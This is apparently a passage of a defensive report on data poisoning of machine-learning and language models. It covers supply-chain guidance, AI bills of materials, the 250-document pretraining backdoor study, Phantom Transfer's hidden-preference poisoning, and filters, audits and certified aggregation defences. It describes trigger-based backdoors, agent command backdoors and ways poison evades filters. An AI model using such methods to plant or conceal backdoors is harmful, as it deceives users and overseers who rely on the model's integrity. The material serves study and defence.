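A later allied guide acknowledges that hashes and signatures miss this kind of attack. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* is the New Zealand edition of a guide to AI supply chains that agencies from eight countries, including the NSA, backed in March 2026. It advises organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated systems and test it before letting it in. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of changes, also titled *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), identifies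 this advice as new in that edition. Quarantine gives the army time to find the 100 photographs, but the army still needs a test that can recognise them.

The 2025 guidance also recommends asking suppliers to certify formally that their data or models are free of known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this a good deal, because a broker who has never looked for poison can sign truthfully. A dishonest broker can sign even when he knows the data is poisoned, although the false statement may help the army take action against him later.

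The Coalition for Secure AI is more realistic about signatures, advising users to treat them as claims by a named party. If a claim turns out to be false, users can stop trusting whoever made it. But its paper says that producers who sign their models are "immune to claims of negligence or liability". That seems backwards, because a signature on a poisoned model is evidence of who released it.

The March 2026 guide overstates the evidence in a different way. It says that earlier joint work "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data", and links to the 2025 guidance, which describes poisoning by malicious actors only in general terms and gives no specific case. The 2025 guidance takes its figures on web datasets from the experiments by Carlini and colleagues.

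### Ingredient lists for AI

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of a system's components, including its models, datasets and software. It lets a buyer see what went into a model without reading a complete log. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies already use to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects their programs. For the soldier classifier, the list would include the model the classifier started from, each set of photographs, the suppliers and the hashes.

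The March 2026 guide advises organisations to require such lists and keep them up to date. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of about 50 fields for them. The dataset fields include a hash, the data's origin, and the methods used to collect, clean and label it. The model fields include any earlier models from which the model was fine-tuned or distilled (distillation means training one model on another's outputs). The working group calls these fields "minimum elements" but says they are not mandatory. It also says that a list alone does not secure a supply chain.

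In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that the minimum is not mandatory, so it hardly serves as a minimum. They also consider some fields too vague for organisations to fill in consistently. The two main file formats for software lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already describe models and datasets, and Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI bills of materials internally. But they call practical use "nascent", and they found no broad agreement on what a list must contain.

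CISA published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* in July 2026 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from many other countries. The update adds a signature by the SBOM's author and a hash for each component. It covers AI systems because they are software, but it adds no fields specific to AI and creates no new requirements.

The list often lacks the most useful information. Friedman and Leiserson say that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so buyers cannot learn where the data behind the most widely used models came from. They want the list to record such gaps. CISA also asks that the list distinguish information its author does not have from information its author is withholding. This distinction matters to a military buyer because a supplier who is withholding information could still share it in confidence.

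### Which models to recall

The bad broker gets past every check in the pipeline, but the records become useful once someone discovers what he did. Suppose an intelligence service learns that the seventh batch he sold to the army was poisoned. The army has twelve image models in service. Its log shows that batch 7 went into versions 3 and 4 of the training set, and that three models were trained on those versions. The lineage records show that a fourth model, used on drones, began as a copy of one of the three.

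The army can withdraw those four models and keep the other eight running. It can retrain from version 2, which came before the bad batch, and the deployment dates show which past decisions to review. Without the records, it would have to choose between withdrawing all twelve and leaving a possible backdoor in the field. It would be most likely to miss the drone model, because that model's developers never handled the broker's photographs.

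A search like this works only if the records are complete, and they rarely are for models from outside the agency. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets. If an agency builds on a model that doesn't, it cannot tell from the public description whether a batch of bad data affects that model.

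Friedman and Leiserson propose requiring producers to know what is in their products and be able to answer questions about particular components. This requirement could come before any agreement on what a list should contain. A company could then keep its full list of datasets secret, but it would have to tell the army whether it had used batch 7.

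## The 250-document experiment: screening a pre-training corpus

Poison is especially hard to find in quarantined data when the data is text for pre-training a large language model. Pre-training, the stage before fine-tuning, uses hundreds of millions of documents or more, mostly from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor during pre-training, and that a larger corpus did not require more. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

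### A backdoor that produces gibberish

The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its prompt. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training. Anthropic notes that many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can only be measured after fine-tuning.

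The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens. For each combination of model and corpus size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the corpus. They ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

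They then had the models continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives each token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random tokens can raise it into the hundreds. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

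With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, while the attack failed in all of them with only 100. The 600-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models both learned the backdoor from 250 documents, even though these made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the larger model's. Anthropic's charts show the backdoor emerging fairly suddenly, after a model had trained on somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they train on.

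The same pattern appeared in two smaller experiments. The first resumed the training of a half-trained model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The second fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the second attack.

### What the number does not cover

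Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic later training, although Hershkovitz cites the study as evidence that a few hundred examples can plant backdoors that survive fine-tuning. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test models above 13 billion parameters or complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions.

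Anthropic also plays down the importance of the number of documents, since an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the corpus could make that page longer. Getting any chosen text into the corpus at all is harder, and screening can help prevent it.

### Whether the poison survives later training

An earlier experiment offers some evidence on whether poisoning survives fine-tuning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them into chatbots on clean data. When 0.1% of the pre-training tokens were poisoned, three of four attacks had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. One made the model produce gibberish when given a trigger, another made it repeat its private instructions, and a third, which needed no trigger, biased it towards a chosen product or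 false fact. The fourth, meant to make the model obey harmful requests, had no measurable effect.

The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned. The 250-document experiment used 420,000 poisoned tokens. A gibberish backdoor made from 250 documents might therefore survive fine-tuning too, but neither team tested this.

Harmful behaviour seems to require more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that issue commands on a user's computer. Only the pre-training data was poisoned, and the models then went through three stages of clean fine-tuning. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10% with another. Without a trigger it almost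 never did so, and it scored normally on standard tests.

The weaker trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the only model trained with as few as 2,500 poisoned documents. The stronger trigger was not tested with so few. A security officer should therefore be wary of assuming that 250 documents could make an agent run malicious commands, though nobody has ruled it out.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that their attack grew stronger with size. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival and found that larger models lost more of the bias during fine-tuning (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026). In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, 0.1% poisoned data raised the preference for the chosen company by 19 percentage points after pre-training but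 by less than 3 after fine-tuning. The two experiments planted different behaviours, and both used models far smaller than those a government would buy today.

### What corpus screening consists of today

Developers already filter web text heavily, mainly to improve its quality. Graf and colleagues measured how much poison gets through the filters for Dolma 3, an openly documented corpus. They took copies of real web pages, replaced readers' comments with short poisoned questions and answers, and ran the pages through each filtering step. They published nothing on live sites.

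| Step | What it removes | Share of poisoned pages that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Pages from blocked sites; pages with unusual lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition | 28.8% |
| Language | Pages that do not appear to be in English | 40.4% |
| Quality | Pages that a classifier scores too low for their topic | 47.1% |
| Deduplication | Copies of the same document | No further effect |

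Each percentage is a share of the pages that reached that step, so 5.5% of the poisoned pages passed every step. Only 7.2% of the same kind of pages passed with their original comments, so the filters were discarding pages with comments in general, whether or not those comments contained poison.

Most web pages do not take comments, and the program that extracts their text drops some of the comments on those that do. Allowing for both, Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to poison a random page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus. An attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 through. The filters make an attack harder, but the team thinks automated posting could reach that number.

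Deduplication works against an attacker who posts the same text everywhere, but not against one who varies it. A developer can also use an allow-list, which admits text only from named sources. This could suit a model with a narrow military purpose. For a general model, it would exclude most of the available text, since 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl. An allow-list also depends on the security of the named sources. Zhang and colleagues point out that the developers of an earlier corpus did not apply their toxicity filter to Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

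Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims they had planted. A good rewrite keeps the meaning of a text, including any false claims in it.

### The arithmetic of a dedicated filter

Suppose a developer builds a filter specifically to find poisoned documents. The corpus has 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 250 are poisoned. The filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones (its false positive rate).

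- Poisoned documents flagged: 250 × 0.99, or about 248.
- Clean documents flagged: 259,999,750 × 0.001, or about 260,000.

Only about one flagged document in 1,050 is poisoned. Reading every flagged document at a minute each would take one person more than 4,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The developer can instead discard everything the filter flags, which removes only 0.1% of the corpus and should barely affect a general model. The loss would matter more if the filter's mistakes fell mostly on one kind of text. For example, a filter built around English might discard much of the scarce text in a rare language, which an intelligence agency may particularly need.

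The developer can therefore tolerate false alarms and should worry more about the poisoned documents the filter misses. If an attacker plants n documents and the filter's recall is r, then n × (1 − r) get through.

| Recall | Left from 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for 250 to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | 500 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | Probably none | 250,000 |

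Even 90% recall would leave far fewer than the 100 documents that failed in the experiment. The attacker can plant more, but each improvement in the filter raises the number required. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need "near-perfect recall" to stop poisoning, but a filter with lower recall could still do a lot of good. A recall of 99% would cut the 500,000 documents in their main test to 5,000. Their weaker trigger worked on only about 1% of prompts at two amounts, one below 5,000 and one above it.

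Existing filters do not reach the rates assumed here. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures that caught an average of 98.4% of the poison in 19 test datasets, with a false positive rate of 5.4%. At those rates, the developer would miss four of the 250 poisoned documents and discard about 14 million clean ones. Three rival filters caught 47%, 37% and 7% of the poison on average. Plain text may be harder to filter, because there is no picture to compare with the words.

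The calculation also treats recall as the same for every attack. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run public filters on their own text before posting it. Attackers could then post only the text that passes, and the filter's recall against them would be close to zero, however high it was in laboratory tests. A military developer therefore has some reason to keep its own filter secret, even if the other filters it uses are public.

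### Whether 250 documents are too few to find

Hershkovitz writes that so little poison is "far below the detection threshold of any known statistical outlier method", and that no existing auditing process could realistically flag it. This is plausible for methods that look for a change in the corpus as a whole, since 420,000 tokens will hardly change an average over 260 billion. But a content filter can score each document separately, so a page of random tokens gets the same score regardless of the corpus's size.

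Zhang and colleagues expect that perplexity filters may catch gibberish poison. Souly and colleagues did not run a filter on their documents, so nobody knows the exact recall, but several hundred random tokens in a row should be easy to find. Such a filter would also remove a good deal of harmless garbled text, which developers do not want anyway. The best-known result about tiny amounts of poison thus comes from a type that is fairly easy to screen out.

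Fluent poison is much harder to find. Zhang and colleagues think that their false-belief and instruction-repeating attacks would get past most filters, because the documents are in ordinary English. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary prose planted the backdoor more effectively than imitation chat transcripts, which are easier to spot. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour that never appears in the training data, so a filter that looks for examples of it would find none.

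Hershkovitz is therefore right to worry about detection, but his stronger argument is that poison can look like legitimate data. If a filter cannot distinguish a fluent poisoned document from a clean one, planting 250,000 poisoned documents instead of 250 would not make any one of them easier to recognise.

The attacker has to act first, which gives defenders an advantage. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. If an intelligence service learns of a trigger phrase years later, a simple text search can find every document that contains it, however few there are. This works only if someone has kept the corpus, and a government that buys a commercial model usually has to rely on the developer for that.

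Developers can also screen text by where it came from, which an attacker cannot disguise just by writing well. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering readers' comments separately from the main page, treating sites that allow anonymous posting as riskier, and comparing copies of a page over time to find new additions. They did not test how well these measures work, and some of them would discard genuine discussion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training data to learn which ones survive. An agency could test its filters similarly, by having a separate team write fluent but harmless poison and counting how much gets through.

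## The Phantom Transfer experiment: filtering a fine-tuning dataset

Fine-tuning datasets are often thousands of times smaller than pre-training corpora, so developers can screen each example more closely. For a chatbot, an example is usually an instruction paired with a good answer. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically get these pairs through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities and find them hard to vet. An intelligence agency that wants a model to draft summaries might download 50,000 such pairs. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on poisoned datasets of about that size, and none worked reliably.

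### Filters that search for unusual examples

One kind of statistical filter removes the training examples that make a model less accurate on a small set of trusted examples. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González et al., 2026) describes one such filter, DUTI, which finds the examples that most influence the error on the trusted set. This can catch poison meant to damage a model generally, but it is much less useful against a backdoor unless the trusted examples happen to contain the trigger.

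Another filter, Deep k-NN, compares each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours. It measures nearness using the model's internal representation of each picture, a list of numbers the model computes while producing its answer. A photograph doctored for feature collision is labelled "civilian", but most of its neighbours are labelled "soldier", so the filter removes it. This relies on the other labels in the dataset being correct, as Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE*.

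Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The method uses the fact that a backdoored model can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. For example, the model can label one person "civilian" because of his clothes and another because of the patch. The filter sorts the model's representations of all the "civilian" pictures into two groups and usually treats the smaller one as poison. However, it always produces two groups, even from clean data, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that it may not separate poisoned pictures from clean ones when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

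In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry (2018) first train a model on the untrusted data and collect its representations of all the examples with one label. They centre these representations by subtracting their average, then find the direction in which they vary most. Each example's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. They remove the examples with the highest scores and train the model again.

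Suppose ten photographs have the label "civilian". Eight are clean, and two show soldiers wearing the patch. The model represents each photograph with two numbers, the first for clothing and the second for the patch, though real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers.

| Photographs | Obvious patch: representation | Score | Faint patch: representation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clean | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) | 1 |
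| 4 clean | (−1, 0) | 4 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 poisoned | (0, 10) | 64 | (0, 1) | 0 |

With the obvious patch, the average is (0, 2). The second number has a variance of 16 and the first only 0.8, so the filter scores the pictures on the second number alone. Clean pictures are 2 away from the average and score 4, while poisoned ones are 8 away and score 64. With the faint patch, the average is (0, 0.2). The first number, clothing, now has the larger variance, 0.8 against 0.16, so the filter scores the pictures on clothing instead. A filter that removes the two highest scorers would delete two clean pictures and keep all the poisoned ones.

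All these filters assume that poisoned data differs measurably from clean data. Tran and colleagues define the difference their method requires. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, there must be a cut-off distance along the main direction with fewer than 5% of the clean examples beyond it and fewer than 5% of the poisoned examples short of it.

Attackers can try to break that condition. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues made poisoned examples that each did less damage but looked more normal. They tested them on models that predict a number, a type used in monitoring aircraft engines. Existing filters failed to stop the attack, and in some cases a model trained with a filter performed worse than an unprotected one. Most of the filters also had to be given the fraction of poisoned data in advance.

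### A hidden preference in ordinary answers

Phantom Transfer, which the team published in February 2026 and has since revised, builds on an effect called subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which a model told to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families.

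Draganov and colleagues produced a similar effect with ordinary text and across model families. They had a model with a hidden bias in favor of one subject write short answers to the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset, then removed any answers that visibly referred to the subject. The remaining answers, such as temperature conversions, short definitions and rewritten sentences, looked like training material for a concise chatbot. The four main subjects, chosen arbitrarily, were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom.

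The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 on the answers. They then asked each model to name its favourite religion, leader or country, wording the request 50 ways. Models trained on the clean dataset almost never named the chosen subject, while those trained on the poisoned one named it far more often in nearly every combination. In three additional models, the attack success rate ranged from 6% to 96%.

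### Eleven attempts to remove it

The team first checked that its filters could catch other attacks. A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each found every poisoned example in a dataset with an obvious trigger word. In another test, some examples contained hidden coded answers, and a judge given the code flagged all 1,035 of them and none of the 1,035 ordinary examples.

No version of these two filters flagged more than 6% of Phantom Transfer's poisoned examples, about the same rate at which they flagged clean ones. One judge was given details of how the attack worked, which subject it promoted and which model had written the answers. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini still named the chosen subject after each defence.

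| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting 10% at random (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, tuned to the poison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
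| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest, an outlier detector | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so small differences mean little. Paraphrasing cut the Reagan figure from 78% to 24%, but the figure for the United Kingdom rose, so a defender who did not know the subject could not tell which result to expect. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing and from the informed judge "marginal", which understates the effect of paraphrasing in the Reagan case.

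The classifier trained on answers from the same poisoned datasets, an advantage no real defender would have. Even so, it identified which of the five datasets an answer came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three subjects.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures were designed to find a poisoned minority, but these datasets were poisoned throughout. The team also took representations from a general-purpose sentence model, whereas the original methods use the model trained on the suspect data. The two methods' failure here is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on a partly poisoned dataset.

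The attack probably gets past filters because the signal is spread thinly over thousands of ordinary answers. For example, a judge has no reason to reject an answer stating that 15 degrees Celsius is 59 degrees Fahrenheit. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn during pre-training to associate small habits of wording with particular subjects, so many of these habits together can shift a preference. This would explain why the effect persists after paraphrasing and transfers between model families, but they have not identified the habits.

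The visible content of the answers was also a poor predictor of their effect. In a separate test, answers that openly expressed the preference passed it on less well than innocuous ones, which the team found confusing. The team thought the examples looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

### Questioning the finished model

A developer can also test the model for the effect after training. Draganov and colleagues tried Petri, an automated audit in which one language model prompts the suspect model and another reviews the conversation. With standard instructions, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, while a clean model scored 6.4.

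A much simpler audit did better. The team asked each model four direct questions, such as what it was loyal to, and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. They also audited models poisoned with a triggered version of the attack, which made the models favour Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The informed judge and paraphrasing had also failed to remove this version from the data.

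| Model | Suspicious, preference always present | Suspicious, preference needs a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

The direct questions did not contain the trigger, so a backdoored model was unlikely to answer them strangely. The judge never identified a backdoor from these answers or named either subject. Even for the untriggered attack, it often detected a problem but could not identify it.

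Gemma-3 was the only clean model in the comparison, so these results do not show how often the judge would flag a clean GPT-4.1 or OLMo-2. The judge did flag the triggered Gemma-3 more often than the clean one, at 80% against 10%. An agency could treat such a result as a reason to investigate, but not as proof, because the judge also flagged the clean model in up to 30% of audits.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a more systematic audit that compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. The audit is designed to find poison that makes a model insert chosen content whenever it does a particular task, such as writing verse. The auditor gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks on which their next-word predictions differ most. The auditor then collects both models' answers to those tasks and searches for words or phrases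 that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the auditor reports poisoning.

The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack had worked well. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When the researchers left the poisoned task off the list, it classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also did worse when the harmless training data covered more tasks, because learning those tasks pushed the poisoned one off the three-task shortlist. Extending the shortlist to ten fixed this but more than tripled the computing needed for the second step.

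This audit might catch the simple form of Phantom Transfer if the list included questions about favourites, since "Reagan" would appear repeatedly. Nobody has tried it. A preference that appears only with a trigger would be harder to find, because the auditor would need a task that happened to include the trigger.

### How much of the dataset the attacker needs

The default datasets in Phantom Transfer were 100% poisoned, and the triggered version was half poisoned. In smaller tests, the strength of the attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with twice as many of each. By contrast, adding clean data did little to weaken the backdoor that needed only about 250 documents.

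Someone who slips a few hundred answers into a crowdsourced collection would therefore probably achieve little with Phantom Transfer. The more plausible attacker is a supplier who provides the whole dataset, or the owner of a model whose answers others use for training. An agency could reduce the risk by mixing data from independent suppliers and recording which model wrote each answer. Draganov and colleagues likewise recommend combining provenance with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the finished model.

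Mixing would not stop every attack on fine-tuning data. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for the task-specific attacks that Sun and colleagues audited, poisons about 1% of the examples and uses no trigger. When 1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned, about half of the models Sun and colleagues tested inserted the planted content in at least 60% of their answers on the chosen task.

The behaviour in Phantom Transfer was also only a preference. The experiment did not test whether a model that names Reagan as its favourite president would write slanted summaries of intelligence reports. Nor did it test harmful actions or wrong classifications, so it is not evidence that the same method could make a model mistake soldiers for civilians.

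### Code that works but is insecure

Filters have also struggled with poison that makes up a small part of a dataset. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, fine-tuned three models on 1,200 programming task descriptions, each paired with code. The poisoned pairs contained no trigger for a filter to find. They kept an ordinary description but replaced the secure code with insecure code that did the same job.

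At a poisoning rate of 5%, the dataset contained 60 poisoned examples. Using the model CodeBERT, spectral signatures flagged about 120 examples, but only six were poisoned, the number expected from choosing at random. Using another model, CodeT5+, the method found about 17 of the 60. Activation clustering was erratic, and one version flagged about 61% of a clean dataset.

Semgrep, a program that checks code against known insecure patterns, gave the best results. It found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples, about six times as many as choosing at random would have found, and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. Semgrep had the advantage of rules that describe insecure code, and no such rules exist for detecting a hidden fondness for Catholicism.

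Improta tested small models, two of them with about 220 million parameters, on a small dataset. Her results may not apply to the much larger models that write code today.

### What the more successful defences assume

A defender who has already found some poison can search for more like it. Han and colleagues built an image filter, SAGE, on this idea, with partial funding from US Army and Navy research offices. In the main test, the defender has 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A separate model, trained on other images, measures how similar each remaining image is to each of the 22. The verified images most similar to it get the most weight in a vote on whether it is poisoned.

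For example, suppose that for a suspect picture, each of the two confirmed poisons has a weight of 30 and each of the 20 clean pictures has a weight of 1. The poisons then have 60 of the total weight of 80, or 75%. The filter removes any picture for which the poisons have at least half the weight, so it removes this one.

On a dataset of 50,000 images, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without triggers. It removed fewer than 1,000 images in total and cut the attack success rate from between 15% and 100% to at most 5%. Four backdoor attacks were harder to stop, with success rates falling from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On a second dataset, SAGE found only half the poison, but this still cut an attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

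SAGE assumes that the verified pictures have the right labels and that the confirmed poisons resemble the rest. Finding the first two poisons may be difficult, since in a study cited by Han and colleagues, professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisons with subtle changes and correct labels. An army that had just exposed a dishonest data broker might have confirmed examples to start from, but the filter would help less if the broker had varied his poison. Han and colleagues tested only images, and did not test an attacker trying to evade the filter. In Phantom Transfer, even a classifier trained on thousands of poisoned answers could barely recognise more of them.

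STIFLE, a defence from Egan and colleagues, targets subliminal learning and does not require the defender to know the hidden trait. The defender obtains several datasets that the same suspect model generated for different tasks, and fine-tunes a separate copy of one base model on each. The useful skills differ between tasks, but the hidden trait should change every copy's parameters similarly. The defender calculates this common change and subtracts it. Exaggerating the change instead can reveal the trait. For example, a model trained to favour a particular animal starts mentioning it in answers to unrelated questions.

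In the reported tests, STIFLE removed preferences for animals with little effect on the models' performance. The same 7-billion-parameter model wrote the data and learned from it, so the tests do not show whether STIFLE would work on Phantom Transfer between model families. The method also assumes the suspect model expresses the trait consistently in all its datasets, and Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the training process instead. Its method, liminal training, reduced the transfer of animal preferences while keeping much of what the models were meant to learn, though the amount of transfer varied by model and animal.

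## Deep Partition Aggregation: training that tolerates some poisoned data

Most of the filters described so far let some poison through, so some models will train on it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to train a classifier so that each of its answers comes with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the answer would stay the same if an attacker corrupted up to a stated number of training examples.

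### One model per group

The method first divides the training examples into k groups. A hash function turns each example into a number, and the remainder after dividing that number by k gives the group. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the number. If there are 250 groups and a photograph's pixel values add up to 1,204,817, the remainder is 67, so the photograph goes into group 67. The developer then trains a separate model on each group. When a new photograph arrives, all 250 models vote on its label, and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed rule breaks ties.

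A photograph's group must depend only on the photograph itself. If a program assigned photographs to groups in turn, an attacker could insert one at the front and move every later photograph into a different group. The same group must also always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the photographs in each group and fix the random numbers used in training.

### Deriving the certificate

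An attacker who adds or removes one photograph changes one group, and therefore at most one model's vote. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, so the gap between them shrinks by two.

Suppose the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. After r additions or removals, the gap is at least n₁ − n₂ − 2r, and the answer cannot change while that number is above zero. If it is exactly zero, the tie rule decides. The certificate is therefore

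r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the tie rule favours the runner-up and 0 if it favours the winner.

Suppose 170 of the 250 models label a photograph "soldier", 40 label it "civilian", and the other 40 are split among labels such as "police officer". "Soldier" leads "civilian" by 130 votes. If an attacker adds 65 photographs and each switches one vote from "soldier" to "civilian", the two labels tie at 105. If the tie rule favours "soldier", the certificate is 65, because a 66th photograph could make the count 104 to 106. If the tie rule favours "civilian", the certificate is 64.

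Altering a photograph counts as two changes, because it removes the original and adds a new version that may fall into a different group. The same vote is therefore safe against only 32 altered photographs.

The army can use this certificate even if its training data is not clean. If attackers planted at most 65 of the training photographs, models trained without those photographs would have given the same answer. This holds whatever the planted photographs look like, so the certificate covers clean-label poison and backdoors, unlike the narrower guarantees that Hershkovitz considers typical.

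Each certificate applies to a single photograph. If the models split 130 to 110 on the next one, its certificate covers only about ten additions to the training data. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If models trained on clean data would mistake a soldier in unusual camouflage for a civilian, the certificate guarantees only that a limited number of additions won't change that wrong answer.

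Even a unanimous vote of 250 models gives a certificate of only 125. The 100 doctored photographs that the dishonest broker sold the army would exceed the limit of 65 in the example. A filter that caught half of them would leave 50, which is within the limit. The filter would have to judge each photograph separately, because otherwise the poisoned photographs could affect which clean ones the filter removed from other groups.

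### When the poison reaches too many groups

The certificate assumes that one bad picture can control a model. In practice, an attacker usually needs several per group, so voting can work far beyond the guaranteed limit. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 classes. They added a black patch to randomly chosen training pictures, gave those pictures a false label, and compared a single model with a vote of 16. The certificate for 16 models can never exceed eight changes. The table shows attack success rates.

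| Poisoned pictures | Large patch, one model | Large patch, 16 models | One-pixel patch, one model | One-pixel patch, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

With 384 poisoned pictures, each group contained about 24 of them. That was enough for almost every model to learn the large patch, so voting gave almost no protection. The one-pixel patch was harder to learn, and even 240 examples per group were not enough.

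Wang and Feizi explain that these attacks need a minimum number of poisoned examples, so poisoning a fixed percentage of the data is not enough when the dataset is small. The experiment with 250 poisoned documents found something similar in language models. Splitting the data divides the poisoned examples among the groups, so the attacker has to supply more of them.

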